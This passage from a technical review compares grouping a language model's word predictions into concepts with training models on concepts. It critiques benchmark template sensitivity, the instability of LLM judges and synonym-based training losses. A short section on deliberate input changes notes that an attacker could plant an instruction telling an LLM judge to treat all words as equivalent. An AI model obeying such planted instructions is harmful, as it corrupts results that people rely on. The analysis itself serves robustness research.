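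Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests. For these, the conventional method compares the probabilities of the options, and the researchers used it only for the four open models. In the alternative method, each model writes a reply, and an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, decides whether the reply means the same as the correct answer.

To find out whether the template affects which model looks best, the researchers ranked the models by accuracy under each template. They then compared the rankings for every pair of templates using Spearman's rank correlation:

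$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{k=1}^{K} d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

Here $K$ is the number of models and $d_k$ is the difference between model $k$'s two ranks. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With four models, swapping two adjacent models in one ranking gives 0.8. The table shows the average over all 66 pairs of templates.

| Benchmark | Option probabilities, four open models | LLM judge, same four models | LLM judge, all seven models |
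|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The first two columns of figures are the fair comparison because they cover the same models. Adding the three commercial models makes the rankings look steadier, because a change of template would rarely put an open model above a commercial one. On ARC-Challenge, the commercial models were 94% to 96% accurate and the open ones 83% to 90%.

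The improvement on ARC-Challenge is large, but the rankings on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, still varied a lot. If the four models have similar accuracy on GPQA, small changes would be enough to reorder them.

Individual models also looked much more consistent when the judge scored their answers. Across the 12 templates, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% when the researchers compared option probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The lowest score, 25%, is about what guessing would give on questions with four options. A new template is unlikely to have removed almost all of the model's knowledge, so the conventional method of comparing probabilities was probably failing to detect its answers.

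These results don't isolate the effect of marking by meaning, because the researchers replaced both the option probabilities with written replies and the fixed rule with a judge. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that reading written replies could account for part of the improvement even without a judge.

NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, gives a cleaner comparison because both methods mark written answers. The conventional method counts the words an answer shares with the reference answer, so it can penalise a correct answer for using different words. For one open and three commercial models, the average correlation between rankings was 0.59 with this method and 0.87 with the judge. (The 0.59 is from Hua and colleagues' table; their text gives 0.40.) Of the six benchmarks, NarrativeQA comes closest to testing what happens when a program treats several wordings as one answer.

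On MATH, a set of maths problems, the judge made almost no difference. The correlation was 0.96 with either method, because the conventional program can detect when expressions are equal. Where precise rules can identify equivalent answers, they may therefore work as well as a language model.

### Answers that still change from right to wrong

To check the judge, Hua and colleagues had people mark 3,600 answers that one model gave to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. People's marks closely matched the judge's. For 73% of the 300 questions, the model was either right under every template or wrong under every template.

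| Benchmark | Model | Same mark under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma 2 | 86% |
| OpenBookQA | Gemma 2 | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA | Gemma 2 | 52% |

Hua and colleagues take these figures as evidence that templates have little effect on whether an answer is right. That conclusion seems too strong for GPQA, where the template made the difference between right and wrong on almost half of the questions, and for the 27% of all questions on which the mark changed at least once.

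On the other hand, 27% isn't the flip rate for a single change of template, because 12 templates give the answer to each question many chances to change.

The ARC-Challenge results also show that average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. Gemma 2's accuracy hardly varied between templates, yet whether its answer was marked correct changed on 7 of the 50 questions that people checked. Some answers must have become right while others became wrong.

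The marks also miss changes from one wrong answer to another. A model that gives 12 different wrong answers to a question gets the same mark each time, so the share of questions with the same answer under every template is at most 73%. SimpleQA's 88% has the same limitation, since it would include any questions the model got wrong every time.

### What this means for a concept layer

A concept layer could change which answer ranks first, while these methods only read or grade an answer the model has already chosen. In the parent-teacher example, a model that always takes the most probable word writes "teacher" (.22) rather than "mom" (.20) or "mother" (.18). "Mom" and "mother" together have a probability of .38, but reading the whole reply won't recover that total, and a judge can only decide whether "teacher" is correct.

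The judge is also given the correct answer and only has to sort completions into two classes, right and wrong, whereas a concept layer has to sort every completion without being given the answer.

The templates from Hua and colleagues change the instructions and the format, but concept-BERT receives only a sentence with a gap. The misspellings from Wang and colleagues are closer to the changes a concept layer would have to withstand, although the models in that test answered with letters, which have no synonyms to group.

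The two studies are more useful as a warning about measurement. The size of the effect on ARC-Challenge shows how misleading it could be to compare changes in BERT's exact words with changes in a concept layer's groups.

### Judges that depend on how they are asked

If an LLM judge decides which completions belong together, the concepts change when its verdicts change, so the judge can be a source of instability. Several studies from 2026 measured how much a judge's verdict depends on the wording of its instructions.

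*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items in four tasks. The judges decided whether a statement was correct, rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, chose the more relevant of two passages, and chose the better of two responses. Each item gave the judges the same text with two versions of the instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?"

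A judge may also give different verdicts when it receives exactly the same prompt twice. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore measured the cost of rewording as:

$$\Delta = \text{agreement between wordings} - \text{agreement on a repeat}$$

For example, one of the judges, Claude Haiku, gave the same coherence rating 79.2% of the time when the instructions changed and 99.8% of the time when they didn't. Rewording therefore cost it 20.6 percentage points of agreement. These are the averages for all judges whose agreement on a repeat was at least 90%:

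| Task | Judges | Average loss from rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary, from 1 to 5 | 19 | 18.1 points |
| Correctness of a statement | 24 | 5.7 points |
| Better of two responses | 20 | 4.5 points |
| More relevant of two passages | 24 | 3.4 points |

Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. But models from the same company often behave alike, so the 25 judges aren't 25 independent pieces of evidence. After allowing for this, only the losses for coherence and correctness were clearly above 2 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues chose 2 points as the threshold for a loss large enough to matter, but they did so after seeing the first judge's results.

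They left out judges with low agreement on a repeat because the subtraction can make an erratic judge look stable. A judge that answers yes or no at random agrees with itself half the time, whether or not the wording changes, so its loss from rewording would be 0.

Much of the loss for coherence came from the number of possible ratings. When the researchers merged the ratings into two classes, 1 to 3 and 4 to 5, the average loss fell from 18.1 points to 7.4, even though the judges' original ratings were the same in both calculations. Coarser classes can therefore reduce the measured change without making the underlying system any steadier.

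Among three Qwen3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, size didn't predict how much a model lost from rewording. Nobody independently checked whether each pair of instructions required exactly the same judgement, so a small difference in meaning would count as instability. The study also included no OpenAI models.

Bellibatlu and colleagues present their work partly as a reply to Hua and colleagues. Researchers who use a judge to remove the effect of wording from a test need to know how much the judge's own instructions affect the result. Hua and colleagues replaced the judge with GPT-4o-mini on ARC-Challenge, and the correlation hardly changed (0.96 instead of 0.95). This shows that their result didn't depend on one particular judge, but it doesn't test different instructions for the same judge.

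### Agreement about content and correctness

No *JudgeSense* task requires the judge to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks closer to this, in which judges scored answers against a correct answer and rated how closely one text's content matched another's. It tested five models with five wordings of each instruction, in 825 combinations of model, wording, task and data.

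The main measure was Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When the models received the same prompt five times, kappa was 0.89. It was much lower across different wordings, averaging 0.40 according to the paper's table but 0.24 according to its text.

Kappa was 0.47 for scoring answers against a correct answer and 0.39 for comparing content. One of the five models, gpt-oss-120B, had a kappa of 0.85 for correctness but only 0.32 for comparing content. Zheng and Shani used this model to decide which synonyms fit a sentence. A judge can therefore be consistent on one task and inconsistent on another that seems similar. But these scores used a scale from 1 to 5, and a yes-or-no decision about a synonym may be more consistent.

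Subasic and colleagues also had ten people score answers on 650 examples, using the same reworded instructions. The people's kappa was 0.80. This suggests that people cope with rewording better than the models do, but the comparison is uncertain because the researchers normalised the human figures to run from 0 to 1. If the original scale ran from −1 to 1, 0.80 would correspond to an ordinary kappa of 0.60, which is still above the models' average but by a smaller margin.

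The changed scores sometimes put a different model first. In one test, a judge scored answers from four models to questions from SQuAD v2, a reading comprehension benchmark. Rewording the judge's instructions changed the models' positions in the ranking 43.3% of the time, and GPT-4o ranged from first to third. In a test on everyday dialogue, the ranking never changed.

The SQuAD result weakens the case for treating an LLM judge as a neutral way to mark answers, since the judge in the study by Hua and colleagues also scored answers against a correct one. It doesn't overturn their result, because that judge only had to check whether an answer matched, and its marks agreed well with people's. The ranking test was also small, with 100 examples per task in each of three rounds.

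### Typos and repeats

Misspellings in the instructions can affect a judge too. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, took the instructions for seven judges and made three small changes: typos in five important words, three extra line breaks, or synonyms for five verbs or adjectives. They used a statistical model from educational testing to estimate the underlying quality of each item from a judge's ratings. Then they measured how much quality varied among items with the same rating, and compared this figure across the four versions of the instructions:

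$$C_V = \frac{\sigma_V}{\mu_V}$$

Here $\mu_V$ is the average variance within a rating and $\sigma_V$ is how much that variance differs between versions. A $C_V$ below 0.1 counted as consistent. No judge met both this standard and a separate one for measurement error on every criterion. $C_V$ was below 0.3 for most judgements of text, but ranged from 0.16 to 1.32 for judgements of images.

A high $C_V$ is evidence of a problem, but a low one doesn't show that individual verdicts stayed the same. Two versions of the instructions could assign different ratings to many items and still produce the same spread of quality within each rating, so $C_V$ is not a flip rate.

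More detailed instructions often helped. When GPT-4o rated how natural a dialogue sounded, they reduced $C_V$ from 0.28 to 0.10, and asking the model to reason first reduced it to 0.01. But for GPT-4o-mini on the same criterion, adding reasoning to the detailed instructions raised $C_V$ from 0.21 to 0.47.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), a much smaller study, shows why the number of repeats matters. Two OpenAI models compared pairs of responses to 29 tasks, 50 times per pair. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the majority verdict. Some of this disagreement may come from the order of the responses, which varied between repeats. The responses were also close in quality, which makes disagreement more likely.

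Yagubyan then tried a second prompt on 10 of the tasks, with 20 repeats for each prompt and model. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Twenty cases are too few to estimate the rate accurately. The second prompt also contained step-by-step instructions, so it was more than a rewording. Where the verdicts were almost evenly split, the majority could also have changed by chance.

Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the average disagreement between repeats to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other. A test of a concept layer with an LLM judge would therefore need repeated runs on the unaltered sentence even at temperature 0.

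### Which changes reach the grouping

These studies mostly changed the judge's instructions and kept the items the same. But in a working concept layer, the builder would write the instructions once, and the input sentence would change with every use. Sensitivity to the instructions would affect which concepts the layer produces, but it wouldn't by itself make the concepts change when a user makes a typo.

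The typo could still affect the verdict because the judge's prompt includes the user's sentence. Suppose a judge has to decide whether "mom" could replace "mother" in "I went to the parent teacher confrence with my ____." The misspelling should make no difference to the answer. To measure whether it does, researchers would need to change only the sentence and keep the instructions and the two words fixed.

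A fixed vocabulary like Conceptizer's avoids this problem, because the judge does its work before anyone uses the layer.

### Voting over several wordings

Combining the results from several wordings of an input can reduce sensitivity to wording. Concept-BERT does something like this when it counts how often a word appears across paraphrases. A simpler version would find the top concept for each paraphrase and choose the most common one.

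If each wording gives the right concept 80% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority vote over five wordings would be right about 94% of the time. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because the same model processes every wording and is likely to repeat some of its mistakes. If it made the same mistakes on every wording, voting wouldn't help.

Subasic and colleagues tested voting with judges by combining the scores from the five wordings of the instructions and measuring how well the results correlated with human scores on three datasets. One method took the average. Another used a score only if more than half of the wordings agreed on it. A third did the same but used the average when there was no majority.

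| Data | Original wording alone | Average | More than half agree | More than half agree, otherwise average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPHELD | .42 | .54 | .63 | .61 |
| Topical-Chat | .47 | .55 | .62 | .51 |
| LLM-Arena | .49 | .54 | .55 | .52 |

Averaging did better than the original wording on all three sets. Voting appears to do better still, but it apparently leaves out examples without a clear winner, which are probably the hardest. Across all tasks with more than two possible scores, more than half of the wordings agreed in only 59% of cases. When the researchers kept every example by using the average when there was no clear winner, voting did better than plain averaging on one set and worse on the other two.

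The vote therefore seems to help largely by showing when not to answer. Similarly, if different paraphrases lead to different top concepts, a concept layer could report that the result is uncertain instead of choosing one.

Subasic and colleagues didn't compare five wordings with five repeats of the same wording, so some of the improvement could come from combining more scores. They also trained a small model to predict which examples needed more than one wording, which cut the average number of calls from five to about two.

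These votes were over reworded instructions, and voting over reworded inputs raises a further problem. If someone types "confrence" and a rewriting tool returns five sentences with "conference", BERT's predictions may be steadier because the tool corrected the spelling, not because they were grouped into concepts. A test with typos should therefore also run BERT on the sentence after an ordinary spelling checker has corrected it. If those predictions are as stable as the vote, the extra wordings aren't needed for this kind of change.

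### Changes chosen to mislead

Random typos don't measure how well a layer resists deliberate attacks. If 1 in 100 possible typos changes the top concept, the flip rate is 1%, but an attacker who tries 300 independently chosen typos has about a 95% chance of finding one that changes it.

Suppose a layer adds up word probabilities within fixed groups, and the leading concept is ahead of the next by $m$. A change to the input can put another concept ahead only if the word probabilities before and after the change differ by a total variation distance of at least $m/2$. This is because the smallest shift that closes the gap moves probability directly from the leading concept to the next one, and each unit moved reduces the lead by two.

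Grouping can make the top result harder or easier to change. In the parent-teacher example, the mother concept leads "teacher" by .16, so an attacker would need to move at least .08 of the probability to draw them level. Without grouping, "teacher" leads "mom" by .02, so moving .01 would be enough. Grouping has the opposite effect in the earlier example, where the two wordings of idea A have probabilities of .30 and .22 and the only wording of idea B has .48. There, the leading word is ahead by .18, but the leading concept is ahead by only .04.

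This limit applies to how far the probabilities must move, and changing a single letter might move them a long way. The limit no longer holds if the layer forms new groups for every sentence. If an LLM judge forms the groups, an attacker could add an instruction for the judge to treat all the words as equivalent.

Concepts inside the network need a separate test. A sparse autoencoder's features depend on the network's internal activity, so changing the input could in principle change which features are active without changing the model's answer. Someone who relied on those features to understand the model would then get a different explanation for the same answer. The answer could also change while the features they are watching stay the same. A test of deliberate input changes should therefore search for inputs that change which features are active, rather than reuse inputs known to change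 the model's answer.

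## Grouping predictions afterwards compared with training on concepts

A concept layer adds computation to every prediction. The alternative is to train the model further, so that it learns to give probability to every wording that fits. This takes hours at the start, but afterwards the model runs at its usual speed.

Unlike grouping, though, training leaves related words as separate predictions. After Zheng and Shani trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with Conceptizer, the model gave "protection" a probability of 42.1% and "safety" 25.5% in the sentence about the sun. A program that needs one score for the idea still has to add the two probabilities.

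The training methods compared here all define a concept as a set of words, unlike models such as ConceptLM, whose "concepts" are learned codes for chunks of four tokens.

### Three ways to reward synonyms

Ordinary training rewards a model only for the word that actually came next. Iyer and colleagues and the method in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* instead reward a set $T$ of words that fit, but they score the set differently. Iyer and colleagues use the first of these losses, and *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* uses the second:

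$$L_{\text{separate}} = -\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\log p(t) \qquad\qquad L_{\text{pooled}} = -\log\sum_{t \in T} p(t)$$

Suppose "mom" has a probability of .20 and "mother" .18, as in the parent-teacher example. With natural logarithms, the separate loss is 1.66 and the pooled loss is 0.97. If the probabilities change to .37 and .01, the total is still .38, so the pooled loss stays the same. The separate loss rises to 2.80, because it penalises the low probability of "mother".

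The separate loss is therefore more sensitive to bad synonyms. If the set for "cake" also contains "pie" and "cookie", the separate loss is lowest when each word has a probability of one third, even in a sentence about a wedding. With the pooled loss, the model can leave nearly all the probability on "cake".

Zheng and Shani's loss compares the model's concept probabilities, $p(c)$, with a target, $q(c)$, built from the word that came next and its accepted synonyms:

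$$L_{\text{concept}} = -\sum_c q(c)\log p(c)$$

They show that ordinary training and the two losses above are special cases of this one, apart from words that split into several tokens. But the model can't always reach the target. In the sentence about the sun, the target for concept 1450 is 68.7%, but the concept can never get more than 50%, because each of its tokens also belongs to at least one other concept. For the Llama models, 57.9% of the training targets are higher than the main concept can reach, though training can still move the model towards them.

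### Training on synonyms and broader terms

Iyer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B further on YouTube comments, abstracts of scientific papers and New York Times abstracts, all published after the model's release in April 2024. For each noun, they collected either synonyms or broader terms, such as "dessert" for "cake". They trained each version of the model on about 8,000 sentences.

Half of the concept models used the separate loss. The other half were trained in the ordinary way on copies of the sentences with the original nouns replaced by the alternatives. Word-level baselines were trained on repeated copies of the unaltered sentences.

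Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is 1 divided by the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to each token, so lower is better. These are the results on unaltered text for models trained and tested on a mixture of the three sources:

| Training | With synonyms | With broader terms |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss, alternatives from a language model | 2,717.3 | 243.7 |
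| Concept loss, alternatives from WordNet | 2,717.3 | 227.7 |
| Replaced nouns, alternatives from a language model | 141.0 | 55.5 |
| Replaced nouns, alternatives from WordNet | 130.5 | 63.9 |
| Word-level baseline | 122.7 | 63.3 |

The concept loss made the models much worse at predicting ordinary text. Ordinary training on text whose nouns had been replaced with broader terms gave the best result, 55.5. With synonyms, which are closer to what a concept layer groups, every concept model did worse than the baseline.

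### Tests on a different kind of text

Iyer and colleagues also claim that concept training makes models more robust to domain shift, a change in the kind of text. They divided each model's perplexity on one kind of text by the perplexity of the corresponding model trained on that kind. A ratio near 1 means the model did about as well as the one trained on that kind of text. The baselines were supposed to be scored on ordinary perplexity, and the concept models on how well they predicted the alternatives.

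Concept models had the best ratio in 10 of 12 comparisons, but most of these wins are doubtful. Three come from dividing by a very poor result. The synonym models trained on a single source had concept perplexities of about 4 on the mixed text, while the one trained on the mixture had 269.3. Dividing 4.12 by 269.3 gives 0.015, a ratio that is so low mostly because the mixture-trained model did badly, not because of robustness.

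Only six of the 12 comparisons involve a kind of text that was absent from training. Concept models won five of them, but in all five, both perplexities in the ratio were above 160,000. For example, when tested on news, a model trained on YouTube comments had a concept perplexity of about 223,000, and the corresponding model trained on news had 471,000. The ratio of 0.47 suggests that training on YouTube comments is better for predicting news than training on news. On ordinary perplexity, the two models scored 247 and 205, so the one trained on news did better, as expected.

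Even a sound result here wouldn't show that a model resists small changes to its input. Domain shift changes the vocabulary, style and subject of the text, and perplexity measures how well the model predicts that text on average. A model could predict news and YouTube comments equally well yet change its answer when someone misspells "conference", or it could handle typos but do badly on scientific abstracts because it hasn't learned the terms.

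### The seven benchmarks

Iyer and colleagues then trained every model briefly on each of seven classification tasks. They report that concept models were consistently better than the word-level baselines. The table gives the best accuracy from each group on six of the tasks:

| Task | Best concept model | Best word-level baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions in conversations | 86.7% | 85.9% |
| GLUE (language understanding) | 85.7% | 83.4% |
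| Hate speech | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 85.5% | 87.2% |
| Fake news | 71.8% | 71.3% |
| Logical fallacies | 54.7% | 52.7% |

The seventh task, spam detection, left little room for improvement because Llama-3-8B was already 98.1% accurate without the extra training on concepts or words. The best concept model was 98.9% accurate.

So the gains were not consistent, because a baseline scored highest on SNLI and the two approaches tied on hate speech. The comparison also favours the concept models, because there were 32 of them and only eight word-level baselines. The best of 32 scores will usually be higher than the best of eight, even if the training makes no difference.

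On SNLI, the 16 models trained with the concept loss averaged about 61%, compared with about 83% for the baselines. Several of the 16 scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The final training on each task lasted only 100 steps, which may partly explain why the scores varied so much. The table may also contain an error, because two models that should have learned broader terms from different sources have identical scores, to four decimal places, on six of the seven tasks.

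### Pooling the probability of synonyms

*Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* has stronger controls. The researchers trained nine Llama, Qwen and Falcon models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using 8,000 short texts and three random starts for each setting. They applied the pooled loss to nouns, verbs and adjectives. To find synonyms, they took the model's 100 most probable words and kept those whose vectors were close to the original word's. In a second version, an instruction-tuned model chose the synonyms.

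The trained models' vectors matched human judgements of sentence similarity better than any baseline's did. One baseline used random words in place of the synonyms. A little of this random training helped, but more of it did harm. With real synonyms, the benefit grew as the concept loss was given more weight. This is good evidence that the meaning of the words mattered.

Another baseline, much like the best set-up from Iyer and colleagues, replaced words with their synonyms and trained in the ordinary way. It also did worse than the pooled loss. Both are training methods, so this result doesn't show how either compares with grouping a frozen model's predictions.

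Concept training also improved accuracy on science questions but not on commonsense tasks. After concept training, perplexity on ordinary text was about the same as before, and about 1 to 2 points higher than after the same amount of ordinary training.

Similarity judgements improved about as much when the researchers used a quarter of the texts, or applied the concept loss to only one word in each text. But these judgements compare the vectors of whole sentences, so they don't test whether the model ranks completions as people would, which was the claim for concept-BERT.

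### Conceptizer's results

Zheng and Shani trained nine models of similar sizes on far more text, about 200 million tokens. Only 0.15% to 0.24% of the positions in this text had a concept target. They used the concept loss, the ordinary loss, and a third loss that kept each model's other predictions close to the original ones.

Conceptizer was tested on nine models against three baselines: the original model, ordinary further training, and training with randomised synonyms. This gave 27 comparisons for each group of tasks. Conceptizer did better in 26 of them on knowledge questions, and in 26 on tasks about sentiment, emotion and toxicity. On commonsense tasks, Conceptizer, ordinary further training and the original model each came first for three of the nine models.

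Conceptizer's wins are consistent but small. It scored 0.54 to 1.90 points higher than ordinary further training on knowledge and 0.46 to 1.01 points higher on sentiment. The 27 comparisons also aren't independent, because each trained model appears in three of them.

These gains may come from emphasising certain words rather than from learning that several words share a meaning. In a further test, Zheng and Shani removed the synonyms and put the same extra weight on the word that actually came next, which gave each of these words about 400 times the weight of an ordinary token. For the smallest model in each family, scores on all three groups of tasks were comparable to Conceptizer's.

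*Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* reports a similar control, which gave nouns, verbs and adjectives five times their usual weight. The model trained this way matched human similarity judgements less well than the one trained with the pooled loss. Synonyms may therefore matter for sentence similarity even if they aren't necessary for better scores on knowledge questions.

Conceptizer raised the probability of synonyms in new text. For the smallest Llama model, their typical combined probability was 0.46%, compared with 0.22% after ordinary training. The same LLM judge chose the synonyms for both training and this test, so the result partly measures how well the model learned that judge's choices.

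The increase doesn't happen in every sentence. In the sentence about the sun, "safety", "protection", "prevention" and "care" had a combined probability of 75.8% after ordinary training of the small Llama model and 71.4% after Conceptizer. For the small Falcon model, the total was 76.6% after ordinary training and 47.4% after Conceptizer. A layer that added these probabilities would score the idea lower after concept training. This is one sentence from the training data, so it shows only that the two methods don't always reinforce each other.

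### Cost, access and undoing the change

Grouping can take from one run of the model per gap, with a fixed vocabulary, to about 100 runs per gap, with concept-BERT. Training with the method in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* takes half an hour to two hours on one graphics processor. Conceptizer uses a faster processor and takes 7 to 9 hours for the smallest models and about 20 hours for an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

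These figures don't include the work of preparing the synonyms, although Zheng and Shani have published their vocabulary and training data. The concept loss adds little time if someone already plans to train a model further. It made training 5% to 8% longer for the smallest models and 1% to 4% longer for the others.

Access to the model may determine which method one can use. Training with a new loss requires control of the model's parameters. If a provider accepts only training examples, one could still train on sentences with replaced words, as Iyer and colleagues did. A layer that groups sampled answers needs only their text.

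Both approaches can be reversible. Zheng and Shani used a LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters that changes the model's behaviour while the original parameters stay fixed, so removing it restores the original model. But a grouping layer can show the original words and probabilities next to the concepts for every prediction, whereas seeing what a trained model would have predicted before training requires a second run.

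### The missing comparison

Shani's 2026 map sorts concept-aware methods by where concepts enter (during training, in the model's architecture, at prediction time, or in a later analysis of the model's internals) and by whether the concepts come from the model or an outside source. Shani finds it surprising that so few methods work at prediction time, because explicit concepts seem most naturally useful there. The map gives examples rather than a complete list, and Shani doesn't name a best approach.

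Shani says these approaches also lack a shared benchmark. The concept-BERT study used ratings of completions, while the three training studies used perplexity, sentence similarity and accuracy on other tasks. None of the training studies compares its models with a concept layer on a frozen model. Shani co-authored all four studies, so results from an independent group would be valuable.

The test proposed earlier for separating grouping from paraphrasing could fill this gap if researchers also ran it on a concept-trained version of the same model, with and without grouping.

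Without such a test, the choice depends mainly on what the output is for. A layer is the better starting point for someone who needs a readable list of ideas, because concept training alone doesn't produce one. Concept training makes more sense for someone who controls the model and wants its sentence vectors to reflect meaning more closely, but it may add little if they also plan to train the model specifically to compare sentences. *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* added that kind of training, and its effect outweighed that of the concept training.
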